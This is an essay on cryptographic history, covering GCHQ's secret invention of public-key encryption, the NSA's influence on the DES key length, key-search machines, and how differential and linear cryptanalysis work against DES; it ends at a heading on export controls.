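Cocks's scheme is the special case of RSA in which the exponent equals N. Ellis called the differences superficial, though each version had an advantage. An RSA sender can use a small exponent, which makes encryption faster. The recipient in Cocks's scheme decrypts with two small calculations instead of one large one, a shortcut that became well known among RSA users.

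Both methods depend on the difficulty of recovering the primes from N. Cocks estimated that an interceptor would need a number of steps proportional to at least the fourth root of N, which is about 10⁵⁰ steps for a 200-digit N. The legitimate users' work grows only with a small power of the number of digits.

### Williamson's key exchange

Williamson, a childhood friend of Cocks, produced a different method within about two months. *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field* (Williamson, 1974) describes a scheme in which the sender raises the message to a secret power and transmits the result. The recipient raises that to a secret power of his own and returns it. The sender then undoes his own step and sends back the message, now protected only by the recipient's step, which the recipient undoes. This works because the order of the two powers makes no difference, but it requires three transmissions.

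Williamson later found a simpler method, essentially the same as the key exchange in *New Directions in Cryptography*. Cocks dates the discovery to autumn 1974, but Williamson did not write it up until 10 August 1976, three months before Diffie and Hellman's paper appeared. The earlier date therefore depends on his colleagues' accounts, although they had little reason to invent it, and Ellis took care to credit Williamson.

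Williamson had delayed partly because he had lost confidence in the idea. In *Thoughts on Cheaper Non-Secret Encryption* (1976), he admitted that he had "come to doubt the whole theory" because he could not prove that his method was secure. He acknowledged that nobody had such a proof for ordinary ciphers either, but the lack of one still worried him.

### Why the agencies did not use it

GCHQ looked into building a system and preferred Williamson's method for engineering reasons. According to Cocks, the obstacles were that users had no good way to confirm each other's identity and that the technology of the 1970s was "not up to the job". He told Chalkdust that the agency had been right at the time to reject the idea as too expensive. The system would have needed special hardware and would still have been very slow, when its purpose was to save money on distributing keys. GCHQ also debated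 whether to patent the work.

Williamson was more optimistic about the engineering. He estimated that a minicomputer would take about five minutes to agree on a 1,600-bit key, and that special hardware could easily reach the speed of a telegraph line. He described part of the calculation as guesswork but clearly thought the theory needed more work than the machines.

GCHQ shared the discovery with its allies, and the NSA also studied it without adopting it. Boak (1981) explained why in *A History of U.S. Communications Security*, a set of lectures for new NSA staff that the US government declassified in 2015. Boak, one of the two officials who had visited the National Science Foundation in 1977, put "invention" in quotation marks when describing the public discovery, because a British colleague had proposed the identical idea five years earlier. The NSA still classified its own work on the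 subject as secret in 1981, four years after *Scientific American* explained RSA to its readers.

Boak's main objection was that the method might not be secure. Nobody had found a fast way to factor large numbers, but he saw no evidence that many people had tried, and the NSA had not made an all-out effort itself. He also listed practical drawbacks:

- A sender could not decrypt his own message to check it for errors.
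- Anyone who lost his secret primes would expose every message he had already received.
- The key would need about 1,000 bits, all of which had to be used even for a short message, and a single transmission error would ruin the whole text.
- An impostor could supply his own key, pose as someone else and deceive the recipient indefinitely.

Boak concluded that the NSA was "not yet prepared to accept" public-key encryption as "a wave of the future", but he thought it might be useful for sending new conventional keys to small groups of users.

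That became one of its main uses, on a far larger scale than he expected. Schneier (1998) pointed out in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* that people normally use public-key methods to agree on a key for a faster conventional cipher and to sign messages, not to encrypt their data. This avoids most of the delay caused by long keys, because the slow calculation applies only to a short piece of text.

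### What the open discovery added

Digital signatures were the most important addition. Cocks's scheme could have produced them, but neither his note nor Williamson's papers suggested this. Cocks appears to credit Diffie and Hellman's first paper on the subject, published in 1976, with showing Ellis how to solve the authentication problem, which had been one of GCHQ's own objections.

Schneier argued that GCHQ had found the mathematics but never understood its significance. Soldiers communicate through a chain of command, he wrote, so the agency did not face the problem of strangers who needed to talk privately. This is a good explanation of why GCHQ's work lacked digital signatures, but Schneier was wrong to claim that the British had not seen public-key encryption as an answer to key management. Ellis took up the problem because of the cost of distributing keys, and in his 1970 report he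 called setting keys remotely a "very profitable use".

Publication also led people to try to break the new systems. In 1978 Ralph Merkle and Hellman published a public-key scheme based on the knapsack problem, which is to find which numbers in a list add up to a given total. Nobody at GCHQ had anticipated it. In 1982 Shamir showed how to break it, which taught cryptographers that a hard mathematical problem does not guarantee a secure cipher. Later researchers found attacks on careless uses of RSA. In 1996, for example, Paul Kocher showed that an attacker could recover a private key bit by bit from small differences in how long the calculations took.

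A secret system could have had the same flaws, with fewer people looking for them. The agencies hesitated to trust the method because too few people had tested it. By keeping it secret, they had helped to create the uncertainty that Boak gave as his main reason for caution.

Other researchers built on the published work. In 1984 Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali published a scheme that used fresh random numbers for every bit, which prevents the guessing attack that Ellis had noticed. They proved that breaking it was as hard as solving a known problem in number theory. A year later, Neal Koblitz and Victor Miller independently proposed elliptic-curve cryptography, which allows much shorter keys. Shamir asked in 1984 whether a person's name or address could serve as a public key, and in 2001 Cocks himself published one of the first practical answers.

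### The disclosure in 1997

Ellis had written his history for the record, and in it he defended the secrecy. He argued that most scientists gain by publishing first, but that cryptography is most valuable when adversaries know least about it. He therefore believed cryptographers should disclose their secrets only for historical accuracy, and only once further secrecy is clearly no longer useful.

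GCHQ released the history and some of the original papers in December 1997, shortly after Ellis died. A talk that Cocks was due to give in Cirencester on a new public-key method prompted the release. According to Chalkdust, he and his colleagues expected questions about his earlier work, since rumours had circulated among academics for years. The cryptographer Matt Blaze wrote on an open mailing list that Ellis's history was the most interesting paper he had seen in a while, and that he had heard intelligence staff use the term "non-secret encryption" (Blaze, 1997, *secret history of the development of PK crypto*). Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers* reported that Diffie accepted the claim of parallel invention.

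There is less evidence about why GCHQ had waited so long. According to a LinuxSecurity summary of an interview with Cocks and GCHQ's former chief scientist, the agency wanted to hide how closely it worked with the NSA. The original interview is no longer online, and the summary gets Williamson's first name wrong. Official accounts have contained mistakes too. The NSA's 2021 tribute, *Clifford Cocks, James Ellis, and Malcolm Williamson*, credits Ellis with the factoring scheme, although Ellis wrote that he had left practical methods to others because his number theory was weak.

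### How much the secrecy cost

GCHQ's lead was about six years for the general idea, from January 1970 to mid-1976, and about three and a half years for the factoring scheme. For the key exchange it was about two years, or three months counting from Williamson's written account. The ideas went unused for much longer. Cocks dates the first commercial products to around 1985, fifteen years after Ellis's proof. They included the STU-III, a secure telephone for the US government, which Schneier identified as the first military device to use public-key methods.

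GCHQ was probably right that the hardware was not ready, since the open researchers also waited about eight years after RSA for those products. If GCHQ had published Cocks's note in 1973, banks would have gained little that decade. Inman's recollection that few customers wanted strong encryption supports this. Research probably lost more, because mathematicians did not need special hardware to look for attacks, proofs and better methods, and could have started three to six years earlier.

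But the same facts weaken the case for secrecy. If no one could afford to build the system in the 1970s, foreign governments could not have used it against GCHQ. Secrecy therefore protected little in those years, though it may also have done little harm.

The delay was short only because researchers outside GCHQ's control, first Diffie, Hellman and Merkle and then the group at MIT, found the methods without help from the agencies. GCHQ kept its papers secret for another twenty years after RSA became public, even though there was much less left to protect. Without the open discovery, it would have had even less reason to release them. By the mid-1990s, web browsers were already using public-key encryption to protect connections.

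This case also does not show how long secret ideas usually go unused. Outsiders learned of GCHQ's lead because they had found the same methods themselves and the agency later released its papers. The comparison would miss any idea that an agency still keeps secret and nobody outside has rediscovered. The gap can also be longer. For example, the reasoning behind the S-boxes in DES stayed out of the open literature until 1990.

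## How the NSA influenced the key length of DES

While the NSA was looking for ways to limit what outside researchers published, it was also helping to design a cipher for public use. NBS relied on the NSA to judge the candidates for its standard, and the agency used this position to argue for a shorter key.

### The two calls for a cipher

NBS published its first call for algorithms on 15 May 1973 in the Federal Register, the US government's journal of official notices. NBS intended to publish the chosen design. According to NIST's *Data Encryption Standard*, a retrospective on the project, many people expressed interest but nobody sent an algorithm that met the criteria. The NSA was to devise a cipher itself if nothing acceptable arrived, and according to the NSA history, it began work on one.

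IBM already had a suitable cipher. In 1971, Lloyds Bank had asked the company about securing transactions from a cash dispenser, and the IBM researcher Horst Feistel had sent the bank a cipher called Lucifer. According to the OTA, Congress's technology office, IBM patented both a 64-bit cipher for cash machines and the 128-bit Lucifer. The NSA reviewed them during the patent process and chose not to classify them.

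Howard Rosenblum of the NSA then discovered that Walter Tuchman of IBM was adapting Lucifer for general use. The agency gave Tuchman a security clearance and worked on the design with him. IBM submitted its cipher in response to a second NBS call in August 1974, and NBS, in consultation with the NSA, judged it the best entry. Some NBS staff had come from the NSA, including Dennis Branstad, who coordinated the project, and NSA scientists moved back and forth between the two agencies.

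NBS published the design for comment in March 1975. Diffie (1975) responded from Stanford that May with *Preliminary Remarks on the National Bureau of Standards Proposed Standard Encryption Algorithm*.

### Why the NSA wanted a shorter key

The NSA's staff disagreed about whether to help NBS. A good American standard might hinder foreign intelligence by spreading to Third World governments, drug traffickers and terrorists. But the agency had recently discovered how much the Soviet Union was learning from the telephone calls of the US government and defence firms. This supported the long-held view of Frank Rowlett, a veteran American cryptologist, that securing one's own communications matters more in the long run than reading an enemy's.

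After the NSA decided to take part, its staff discussed how to limit the damage. They considered that a single influential algorithm might drive out competitors, leaving the agency with fewer ciphers to worry about. They also asked whether a cipher could resist everything except a massive search through the keys, yet remain weak enough for someone with very sophisticated and expensive equipment to attack. The NSA worked with IBM to strengthen the cipher against other attacks, including by improving its S-boxes, the small lookup tables that scramble the data. At the same time, it tried to persuade IBM to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and they compromised on 56.

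These two efforts were consistent, because a short key on an otherwise strong cipher keeps out everyone who can't afford the equipment to search the keys. The compromise of 56 bits was halfway between 48 and 64. A 56-bit key has 256 times as many possible values as a 48-bit key, and a 64-bit key has 256 times as many as a 56-bit key. Users of DES still enter 64 bits, but eight of them are used only to check for errors.

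### Where the accounts conflict

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence investigated an allegation that the NSA had forced IBM to reduce the DES key size. Its *Unclassified Summary* (1978) concluded that the NSA had "convinced IBM that a reduced key size was sufficient", but that IBM had made all the pertinent decisions and agreed that the key was more than adequate for commercial use.

IBM's designers said little about the key. Coppersmith (1994), a member of the team, wrote in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* that the NSA had provided technical advice. He explained the design of the S-boxes at length but gave the 56-bit key only as part of the specification. *Report of the Workshop on Cryptography in Support of Computer Security* (Branstad, Gait and Katzke, 1977) records that IBM's designer told an NBS workshop in September 1976 that the published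 draft was exactly what the company had designed and submitted.

These accounts may agree on the sequence of events. If Tuchman and the NSA settled the key length before IBM submitted its cipher, NBS published what IBM submitted, and IBM formally made the decision. But the accounts conflict over the NSA's purpose. The Senate's wording suggests that the agency merely thought a shorter key would protect businesses well enough. According to the NSA history, the agency asked for a much weaker key than it got and was considering how to leave an attack possible. The committee's full study was classified, so its members may have known this, but readers of the public summary did not.

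The 48-bit request appears only in the NSA history, which is not reliable on every detail. It puts the critics' estimate of the cost of breaking DES at about $9 million, but the record of the workshop it refers to gives $20 million. Still, its author had no obvious reason to invent a motive that embarrassed the agency, and the passage was blacked out in an earlier release. Aid reported in *The National Security Agency during the Cold War* that the cuts to the history were under appeal after a request by the National Security Archive, a research group that collects declassified documents. On this point the NSA history is probably closer to the truth than the Senate's account.

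IBM's resistance to a 48-bit key mattered because the experts at the September 1976 workshop judged that length too short for most applications. They considered 56 bits adequate "at present" for business. Shortening the key from 64 to 56 bits had already left an attacker eight fewer bits to find, and the experts agreed that a mathematical method for finding eight to ten bits of the key would be a significant weakness.

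### Diffie and Hellman's machine

Diffie and Hellman thought from the start that 56 bits was too short. In August 1976 Diffie presented a design for a key-search machine to another NBS workshop, and the two later published their case in a computing magazine as *Exhaustive Cryptanalysis of the NBS Data Encryption Standard* (1977).

The attacker starts with a 64-bit block of plaintext and the matching ciphertext. A chip encrypts the plaintext under one key after another until the result matches, and a second pair of blocks confirms that the key is right. Because each trial is independent of the others, many chips can divide the keys among themselves. The machine would have a million chips, each testing one key every microsecond, which gives the following times:

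- DES has 2⁵⁶ = 72,057,594,037,927,936 keys, or about 7.2 × 10¹⁶.
- A million chips at a million keys a second test 10¹² keys a second.
- Testing every key takes 7.2 × 10¹⁶ ÷ 10¹² = 72,000 seconds, or 20 hours.
- On average the right key turns up halfway through, after 10 hours.

Meissner (1976), in *Report of the Workshop on Estimation of Significant Advances in Computer Technology*, reports their cost estimate as $20 million, or about $5,000 per key recovered. These figures imply that the machine would recover about 4,000 keys over its life, running continuously for roughly four and a half years. They expected cheaper computing to cut the cost to perhaps $50 per key within ten years.

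The machine would fill 100 cabinets and draw 400 kilowatts. Diffie argued that it would be easier to build than other large parallel computers because the chips did not need to communicate with each other. A broken chip would matter only if it had been assigned the right key. When someone asked whether anyone could build the machine in secret, he replied that he and Hellman were more worried that the NSA could build one through its normal channels.

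They recommended keys of 128 to 256 bits. Diffie said that only about a fifth of the circuitry in DES depended on the key, so a longer key need not complicate the chip much. Representatives of Collins Radio and Motorola disagreed, saying that the design was already near the limit of what manufacturers could fit on a chip and that a longer key might cause a delay of one or two years. Even if they were right, the delay would have been a minor drawback for a standard that remained in force for more than two decades.

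### The reply from NBS and the NSA

NBS calculated that a single unit of its own DES equipment would need about 17,000 years to try every key. A million such units working in parallel would take about six days, so the figure did not refute Diffie and Hellman's argument.

The stronger objections were about the price and supply of chips. The DES chips manufacturers could make at the time needed 40 microseconds or more per key. A faster technology existed, but the engineer from Motorola thought only one company could supply enough of the faster chips, and not for another four or five years. Others estimated they would cost $50 to $100 each in a single large order. The slower chips would still have been enough for a determined attacker, since a million of them could try every key in 33 days.

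The workshop's engineers also drew up their own designs:

| Design | Completion | Cost | Time to try every key | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modified supercomputer | 1978 | $9–11 million | 23–91 years | Not estimated |
| Parallel machine with standard chips | 1979 | $4 million | 9 years | 70% |
| Fast specialised processors | 1982 | $13.5 million | 3 months | 60% |
| Superconducting circuits | 1990 | $50 million | 1 day | 10% |
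| A million custom chips | 1990 | $72 million | 1 day | 10–20% |

The workshop summary emphasised that a one-day search would cost tens of millions of dollars and would not be possible before 1990. But the engineers saw a better than even chance of a machine that would be ready in 1982, cost less than Diffie and Hellman's and find any key within three months. Such a machine would be slow for reading daily traffic but fast enough to uncover secrets that stay valuable for years.

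The estimates were higher at the September workshop, where one participant put the cost at $200 million and said that nobody would ever build the machine. Most participants thought the key was secure enough for money transfers and companies' confidential data, and that users who needed more protection could encrypt twice. But Morris wrote in a paper on the standard that a 56-bit key left little margin of safety, whether the machine cost $20 million or ten times as much.

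NBS maintained that DES would withstand any practical attack during its expected life and promised to review it every five years. NBS and Tuchman also knew that applying the cipher three times could raise the effective key length to 112 or 168 bits, but NBS did not stress this in its public reply. The critics answered that some data would stay sensitive for more than five years and that DES would be very hard to replace once it was widely used.

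The NSA certified that, to the best of its knowledge, the algorithm had no statistical or mathematical weaknesses. It also recommended that the Federal Reserve use DES for transferring funds. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence reported that the overwhelming majority of the scientists it consulted thought DES was more than adequate for at least five to ten years.

Much of this defence was about whether criminals or commercial rivals could afford to break the cipher. They probably couldn't, but Diffie and Hellman were concerned about a government agency with a large budget. By its own account, the NSA had hoped the cipher would be weak enough for that sort of attacker to break.

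### The machine of 1998

In 1997 a large network of computers found a DES key in about five months. A year later the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American civil liberties group, built a special machine from custom chips to find DES keys. According to NIST, it cost about $130,000 and could find a key in 4.5 days on average. That works out to about 93 billion keys a second, roughly a tenth of the speed of the machine Diffie and Hellman had proposed, at less than a hundredth of the cost.

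Key length greatly affected how long either machine would take to find a key. The table shows the average times, assuming that each machine could test keys of other lengths at the same speed.

| Key length | $20 million machine proposed in 1976 | $130,000 machine built in 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| 48 bits, the NSA's preference | 2 minutes | 25 minutes |
| 56 bits, the compromise | 10 hours | 4.5 days |
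| 64 bits | 107 days | 3.2 years |

After 1998 nobody could reasonably claim that exhaustive search was impractical. The critics had been right that improving electronics would defeat the key, but they had expected it to happen sooner. If the EFF's machine ran for the four and a half years implied by the critics' calculation, each key would cost about $350, well above the $50 they had predicted for the mid-1980s, even allowing for inflation. As far as the public record shows, the Senate's experts were also right in their five-to-ten-year forecast. The EFF could not determine whether the NSA had built a similar machine much earlier.

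The warning about replacement proved the most important. NBS had expected the standard to last about 15 years, but it was still in force after 23, and American financial firms still relied on it for almost all their encrypted transactions. Triple encryption was available by then, but it required running the cipher three times. A 64-bit key would have postponed the problem, but it too would have become vulnerable as chips improved. The 128-bit key that Diffie and Hellman wanted would have made exhaustive search infeasible for the foreseeable future.

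### A cipher that anyone could study

DES also contributed to the growth of open cryptography. Before it, the few researchers outside government had little to practise on, and commercial products were not much help. At the August 1976 workshop, the consultant Herbert Bright compared encryption devices with undisclosed designs to "snake oil", because a typical customer could not test them.

DES gave researchers the full specification of a serious cipher. They had a good reason to attack it, because it became a banking standard in 1981 and then the most widely used cipher in the world. Much of the open research in the following years dealt with DES, and cryptographers compared later shared-key ciphers with it. NIST's retrospective quotes Schneier's view that nothing else did as much to stimulate codebreaking research.

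The history of other systems supports NIST's case for publication, although NIST has an interest in praising its own standard. Makers of digital mobile phones and video disc players kept some of their algorithms secret, but outsiders obtained them through leaks or by taking products apart. Several turned out to be insecure after they were already in wide use. DES survived a quarter of a century of public study, with vulnerability to exhaustive search as its main practical weakness.

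The NSA had not sought this result. It had favoured a single influential algorithm so that it would have fewer ciphers to deal with, but a single algorithm also let outside researchers concentrate their efforts and build on each other's results. These researchers still lacked IBM's reasons for choosing the S-boxes, which the company withheld at the NSA's request. Participants at the September 1976 workshop noted that this made the cipher's security harder to verify independently. Most of them accepted IBM's assurance that the choices made DES stronger, but some critics suspected that the S-boxes hid a back door.

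## Differential cryptanalysis and what the designers of DES kept secret

IBM chose the tables in DES, called S-boxes, to protect the cipher against differential cryptanalysis, but did not say so publicly. This attack follows how the difference between two messages changes as a cipher encrypts them. IBM's team knew about it by 1974. Outside researchers worked it out between 1988 and 1990, and only then could they check how well the S-boxes resisted it.

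### A round of DES

DES encrypts 64 bits at a time. It splits them into two halves of 32 bits and puts them through 16 rounds. The rounds use an operation called exclusive-or (XOR), which gives 0 when two bits are the same and 1 when they differ. In each round, the cipher does the following:

1. It copies the right half, repeats some of the bits to make 48, and XORs these with 48 bits taken from the key.
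2. It divides the result into eight groups of six bits and looks up each group in a different S-box, which gives four bits.
3. It rearranges the resulting 32 bits in a fixed order and XORs them with the left half.
4. It swaps the two halves.

The receiver can undo each round because XORing with the same bits twice restores the original. The S-boxes are the only nonlinear part of the cipher. Coppersmith wrote that DES would be trivial to break if they were linear too.

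### Why the key drops out

An attacker can't trace one known message far through the rounds, because unknown key bits are mixed into the input of every S-box. Tracing two messages together avoids this problem. Suppose the six bits on their way to the first S-box are 000001 in one message and 110101 in the other, a difference of 110100. If the key bits are 010111, the S-box receives 010110 and 100010, which also differ by 110100. Any other key bits would leave the same difference, because they flip the same positions in both messages.

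The attacker still doesn't know what the S-box received, but some output differences are more likely than others. Coppersmith used this input difference as his example. There are 32 pairs of inputs that differ by 110100. If the S-box spread them evenly, each of the 16 possible output differences would occur for two pairs. In fact only eight of them occur at all. These are the counts, taken from the full tables that Biham and Shamir (1993) published in *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard*:

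| Output difference | 0001 | 0010 | 0011 | 0100 | 0111 | 1000 | 1101 | 1111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs out of 32 | 4 | 8 | 3 | 1 | 6 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

An attacker who predicts an output difference of 0010 will therefore be right with probability 8/32, or 1/4.

The output difference also reveals information about the key. In the example, the S-box turns its two inputs into 1100 and 0001, which differ by 1101. Only four pairs of inputs produce that difference, and two values of the key bits could lead to each pair, so eight of the 64 possible values remain. Biham and Shamir then took a second pair of messages, whose values were 100001 and 010101 before the key bits were added by XOR, and whose output difference was 0011. This pair allows six key values, only two of which are among the previous eight. A pair of messages with a different input difference can decide between those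 two.

### Chaining differences through the rounds

This method requires the attacker to know the differences near the end of the cipher, but he can see only the input to the first round and the output of the last. He therefore chooses a starting difference and predicts the most likely sequence of differences through the rounds in between. The probability of the whole sequence is roughly the product of the probabilities at each step.

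The best route that Biham and Shamir found repeats every two rounds. The attacker picks two messages with identical right halves and a particular difference in their left halves. In the first round, the S-boxes receive the same inputs for both messages and so give the same outputs. The cipher then swaps the halves, which moves the difference to the right. In the second round, the difference reaches three neighbouring S-boxes. If all three happen to give the same output for both messages, the left halves stay identical, and the next swap restores the original difference.

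The three S-boxes do this with probabilities of 7/32, 4/32 and 5/32. Multiplying them gives an average over keys of 140/32,768, or about 1/234. The actual probability in any round is about 1/146 or 1/585, depending on whether two particular key bits differ.

In a route of 13 rounds, a pair of messages is certain to follow the route in seven rounds and has a 1/234 chance of following it in each of the other six. The chance that a pair follows the whole route is therefore (1/234)⁶, or about 2⁻⁴⁷, roughly one in 160 trillion. When a pair does follow it, the attacker can work out the key from the remaining rounds.

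Biham and Shamir's early attack covered 15 of DES's 16 rounds. Extending the route by two more rounds would have reduced its probability to about 2⁻⁵⁵, making the attack slower than trying every key. They solved this in *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Full 16-round DES* (Biham and Shamir, 1993) by adding a round at the beginning without lowering the route's probability. The attacker encrypts messages in groups of 8,192, arranged so that some pairs in each group cancel out whatever difference the extra round produces. The 13-round route follows, and the attacker analyses the last two rounds directly.

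### How practical the attack was

The full attack needs about 2⁴⁷ chosen plaintexts, which are messages that the attacker picks. The attacker can discard more than 99.9% of the results immediately, and analysing the rest takes about as much work as 2³⁷ encryptions. Exhaustive search, which tries all 2⁵⁶ keys, takes 512 times as many encryptions as the attack needs chosen plaintexts. (Biham and Shamir counted exhaustive search as 2⁵⁵ encryptions, because a symmetry in DES halves the work.) Their attack was the first published attack on the full cipher that was faster than exhaustive search by this measure.

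Coppersmith objected that the comparison was misleading. An attacker can try keys on his own machines, but a differential attack requires a machine that holds the secret key to encrypt more than 10¹⁵ bytes of chosen plaintext. At a million blocks a second, that would take about four and a half years, whereas the Electronic Frontier Foundation's key-search machine needed only days. If the attacker can only collect messages that other people chose, the differential attack needs about 2⁵⁵ of them and loses its advantage.

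Frequent key changes gave less protection than some people thought. In *Biham and Shamir on cracking DES*, Marc (1993) told a mailing list that the attack was "basically useless" against one-time or short-lived keys. That is true of a key that encrypts only a few messages, but Biham and Shamir had shown that an attacker could collect his groups of messages under as many as 2³³ different keys, and might recover one of the keys while it was still in use. They were thinking of banks, where a single forged transfer could be worth millions. The attack still needed far too much data to be a realistic threat.

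### The design rules

Coppersmith published the rules for the S-boxes in 1994. Their main purpose was to make a difference spread to as many S-boxes as possible. An S-box is "active" when its inputs for the two messages differ, and each active S-box reduces the probability of the attacker's route. The most important rules were:

- For any input difference, at most eight of the 32 pairs may give the same output difference. Each active S-box therefore multiplies the probability by 1/4 at most.
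- If two inputs differ in exactly one bit, or in exactly the two middle bits, their outputs must differ in at least two bits.
- If two inputs have the same first and last bits but are not identical, their outputs must differ.
- If two inputs differ in their first two bits and agree in their last two, their outputs must differ.
- The four output bits of an S-box must affect six different S-boxes in the next round. (Some bits go to two S-boxes, because neighbours share part of their input.)

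Suppose only one S-box is active in a round. Its outer input bits also go to its neighbours, which are inactive, so the difference must be in its two middle bits. At least two of its output bits then differ, and these lead to active S-boxes in the rounds before or after. Coppersmith used arguments like this to show that most routes average at least 1.6 active S-boxes per round. Over 16 rounds that makes about 26, which limits the probability of such a route to around 2⁻⁵¹.

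The exception was a route with three neighbouring S-boxes active in every second round. If each had a probability of 1/4, the three together would have 1/64, and six repetitions would give 2⁻³⁶. IBM's team therefore added a rule for this case and arranged the S-boxes to make the combined probability as low as they could. They got it down to 1/234, which increased the number of messages needed by a factor of more than 2,000. Biham and Shamir later found and used this route, which the team had worked hardest to block.

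An AT&T researcher posting as smb (1994) recommended Coppersmith's paper because it showed how tightly parts of DES fitted together. Biham and Shamir had already measured this by changing the cipher and attacking the result:

| Version of DES | Chosen plaintexts needed |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 2⁴⁷ |
| Each S-box made from four random permutations | 2⁴⁴ to 2⁴⁸ |
| Original S-boxes in a particular different order | 2³⁸ |
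| One entry changed in one S-box | 2³³ |
| S-boxes that spread differences evenly | 2²⁶ |
| Completely random S-boxes | 2²¹ |
| Step that rearranges the S-box outputs removed | 2¹⁹ |

With completely random S-boxes, an attacker would need about two million messages instead of 140 trillion. Much of the difference comes from the rule that two different inputs with the same first and last bits always give different outputs. The S-boxes in the second row follow this rule but are otherwise random, and most of them are nearly as strong as the originals. Anyone could see the rule in the published tables, since each row of an S-box lists the numbers from 0 to 15 once. The order of the S-boxes also mattered a great deal, but the standard didn't explain it.

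Even people who knew about the attack could get the design wrong. After Biham and Shamir published their first results, several researchers suggested S-boxes that produced all output differences equally often. These S-boxes made DES weaker, because two different inputs to a single S-box could then produce the same output, and the attacker no longer needed three active S-boxes at a time.

### Secrecy and rediscovery

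IBM internally called the method the "T attack". Coppersmith wrote that after talks with the NSA, "it was decided" not to publish the design considerations, because they would reveal a technique that worked against many ciphers and so reduce the United States' advantage over other countries in cryptography. He did not say who made the decision.

Researchers working in the open discovered differential cryptanalysis in stages. In 1988 Bert den Boer broke FEAL-4, a four-round cipher from the Japanese telephone company NTT, by comparing encryptions of related messages. Biham and Shamir began their work the same year. In 1989 Shamir demonstrated an attack on an eight-round version of DES at a conference without explaining how it worked. Sean Murphy published the method in 1990 in an attack on FEAL, and Biham and Shamir published their own papers soon after. They finished the attack on all 16 rounds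 of DES in December 1991.

Coppersmith told them about IBM's earlier work shortly before their book went to press. They asked whether this was the strongest attack on DES his team knew of. He refused to answer but repeated that he thought the cipher was still viable. His paper appeared in May 1994, about 20 years after the team had learned of the attack and 17 years after DES became a standard.

Coppersmith said openly that he had helped design the S-boxes and had strong opinions about them. But anyone can check the published tables against his rules, and two researchers who had no part in the design had already measured how well DES resisted differential cryptanalysis. The assurances that IBM and the NSA gave in the 1970s could not be tested this way. Still, this evidence shows only that the S-boxes are strong against that attack, and does not rule out a weakness to some other method.

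### What the NSA knew

The NSA must have known about differential cryptanalysis by the time it discussed secrecy with IBM. According to its own history, the agency helped strengthen the S-boxes, and Coppersmith's reference to an American advantage suggests that the agency saw the technique as valuable for codebreaking. The public evidence is much weaker on whether the NSA found the technique before IBM did.

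Farquhar (2008), in *How far is the NSA ahead of the public crypto community?*, recalled asking an officer of Australia's signals-intelligence agency about differential cryptanalysis in the late 1990s. The officer believed that Gus Simmons, an American cryptographer, had said publicly that the NSA knew the method by about 1965. Farquhar searched for the statement but could not find it. A cryptographer who had worked with the NSA had also told him that the agency called the method the "directional derivative". The different name might suggest that the NSA discovered the method independently, but both claims are hearsay, and Farquhar warned that the officer was often evasive.

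### Linear cryptanalysis

In 1993 the Japanese cryptographer Mitsuru Matsui introduced a different attack on DES, linear cryptanalysis. It looks for places where the XOR of some input bits matches the XOR of some output bits noticeably more or less than half the time. A strong enough bias reveals information about the key. The attack needs about 10¹⁴ bytes of text, a tenth as much as the differential attack, and works with known rather than chosen plaintexts. Coppersmith still considered it impractical, since collecting that much text from the target would be much harder than searching for the key.

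IBM's designers do not seem to have foreseen linear cryptanalysis. They had required that no single output bit of an S-box be close to a linear function of the input bits, which gave DES some protection. A better rule would also have covered combinations of output bits, but as far as Coppersmith could remember, the team had none. Larger S-boxes would also have helped, but IBM had chosen the largest size that would let the whole cipher fit on one chip in 1974.

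A third attack supports the same conclusion. In *An Improvement of Davies' Attack on DES*, Biham and Biryukov used a correlation between the outputs of neighbouring S-boxes to break the cipher with about 2⁵⁰ messages and a similar amount of analysis. They suggested rules that would have prevented the attack. Biham and Shamir had already observed that the S-boxes did not appear to have been designed to minimise the correlation, although they did somewhat better than chance.

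The NSA might have known about linear cryptanalysis and said nothing. *An Open Source Analysis of NSA Cryptologic Capabilities* (Dillinger, 2015) replies to a version of this theory from Dave Howe, another member of the same mailing list. Howe guessed that the agency strengthened DES against the differential attack because IBM already knew about it and might leak it, but left the cipher open to the linear attack to avoid revealing a second secret. His guess fits the facts, but there is no evidence for it. The linear weakness would also have been a poor back door, because the 56-bit key offered an agency with a large budget a far easier way in.

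### Whether the secrecy was justified

Keeping differential cryptanalysis secret protected the NSA's ability to use it against other ciphers, whose designers did not know about the method. DES did not need the secrecy because its designers had built it to resist the attack, and it continued to do so after the attack became public.

FEAL shows how vulnerable those ciphers could be. Its designers at NTT had described it as better than DES in several respects, and they doubled its rounds to eight after den Boer broke the four-round version. Biham and Shamir broke the eight-round version with about 128 chosen plaintexts. American ciphers were vulnerable too. Biham and Shamir broke the 16-round version of Khafre, designed by Hellman's former student Ralph Merkle, in about an hour on a personal computer. They also found that Lucifer, the IBM cipher from which DES developed, was weak when reduced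 to eight rounds.

These examples may exaggerate the practical harm. Open researchers broke FEAL-4 soon after it appeared, so its users had a warning. Organisations that relied on unpublished ciphers between 1974 and 1990 were in greater danger, because only an intelligence agency was likely to be testing those ciphers with this method. The public record does not show how many of these ciphers the NSA broke, so no one can estimate from it the intelligence value of the secret or the harm to those users.

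The secrecy was also risky for people who distrusted DES. A user who suspected a back door in the S-boxes might sensibly have replaced them with random ones, which would have made the cipher much easier to break. Others changed the design to make it faster. Ingrid Schaumüller-Bichl proposed GDES, which she believed was as secure as DES, but Biham and Shamir broke it with six chosen messages in a fifth of a second.

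IBM could probably have said more without revealing the attack. Hellman and his colleagues at Stanford had worked out several of the design rules from the published tables by September 1976, and the rules about changes of one or two bits were in the open literature before 1990. Nobody is known to have used them to find the attack during that time. The rules about how often each output difference occurred were more sensitive, because they would have pointed almost directly to the attack. IBM would have answered some of the critics by publishing the safer rules, though these could not have explained why it had put the S-boxes in that order.

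Coppersmith hoped his paper would end the speculation about a hidden weakness. The critics' suspicion of the S-boxes does appear to have been wrong, but they had no way to tell in 1977.

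## Export controls on encryption and their effect on security

While critics argued about whether DES had a hidden weakness, the US government restricted where American companies could sell it. Until the end of 1996, the State Department treated most encryption products as arms, so companies needed a licence to export them. They could avoid much of the licensing delay by selling a deliberately weakened version abroad, known as export-grade encryption. The government dropped most of these limits in 2000, but many web servers still accepted export-grade keys 15 years later. Researchers showed how attackers could use those keys against ordinary people.

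### How the licences worked

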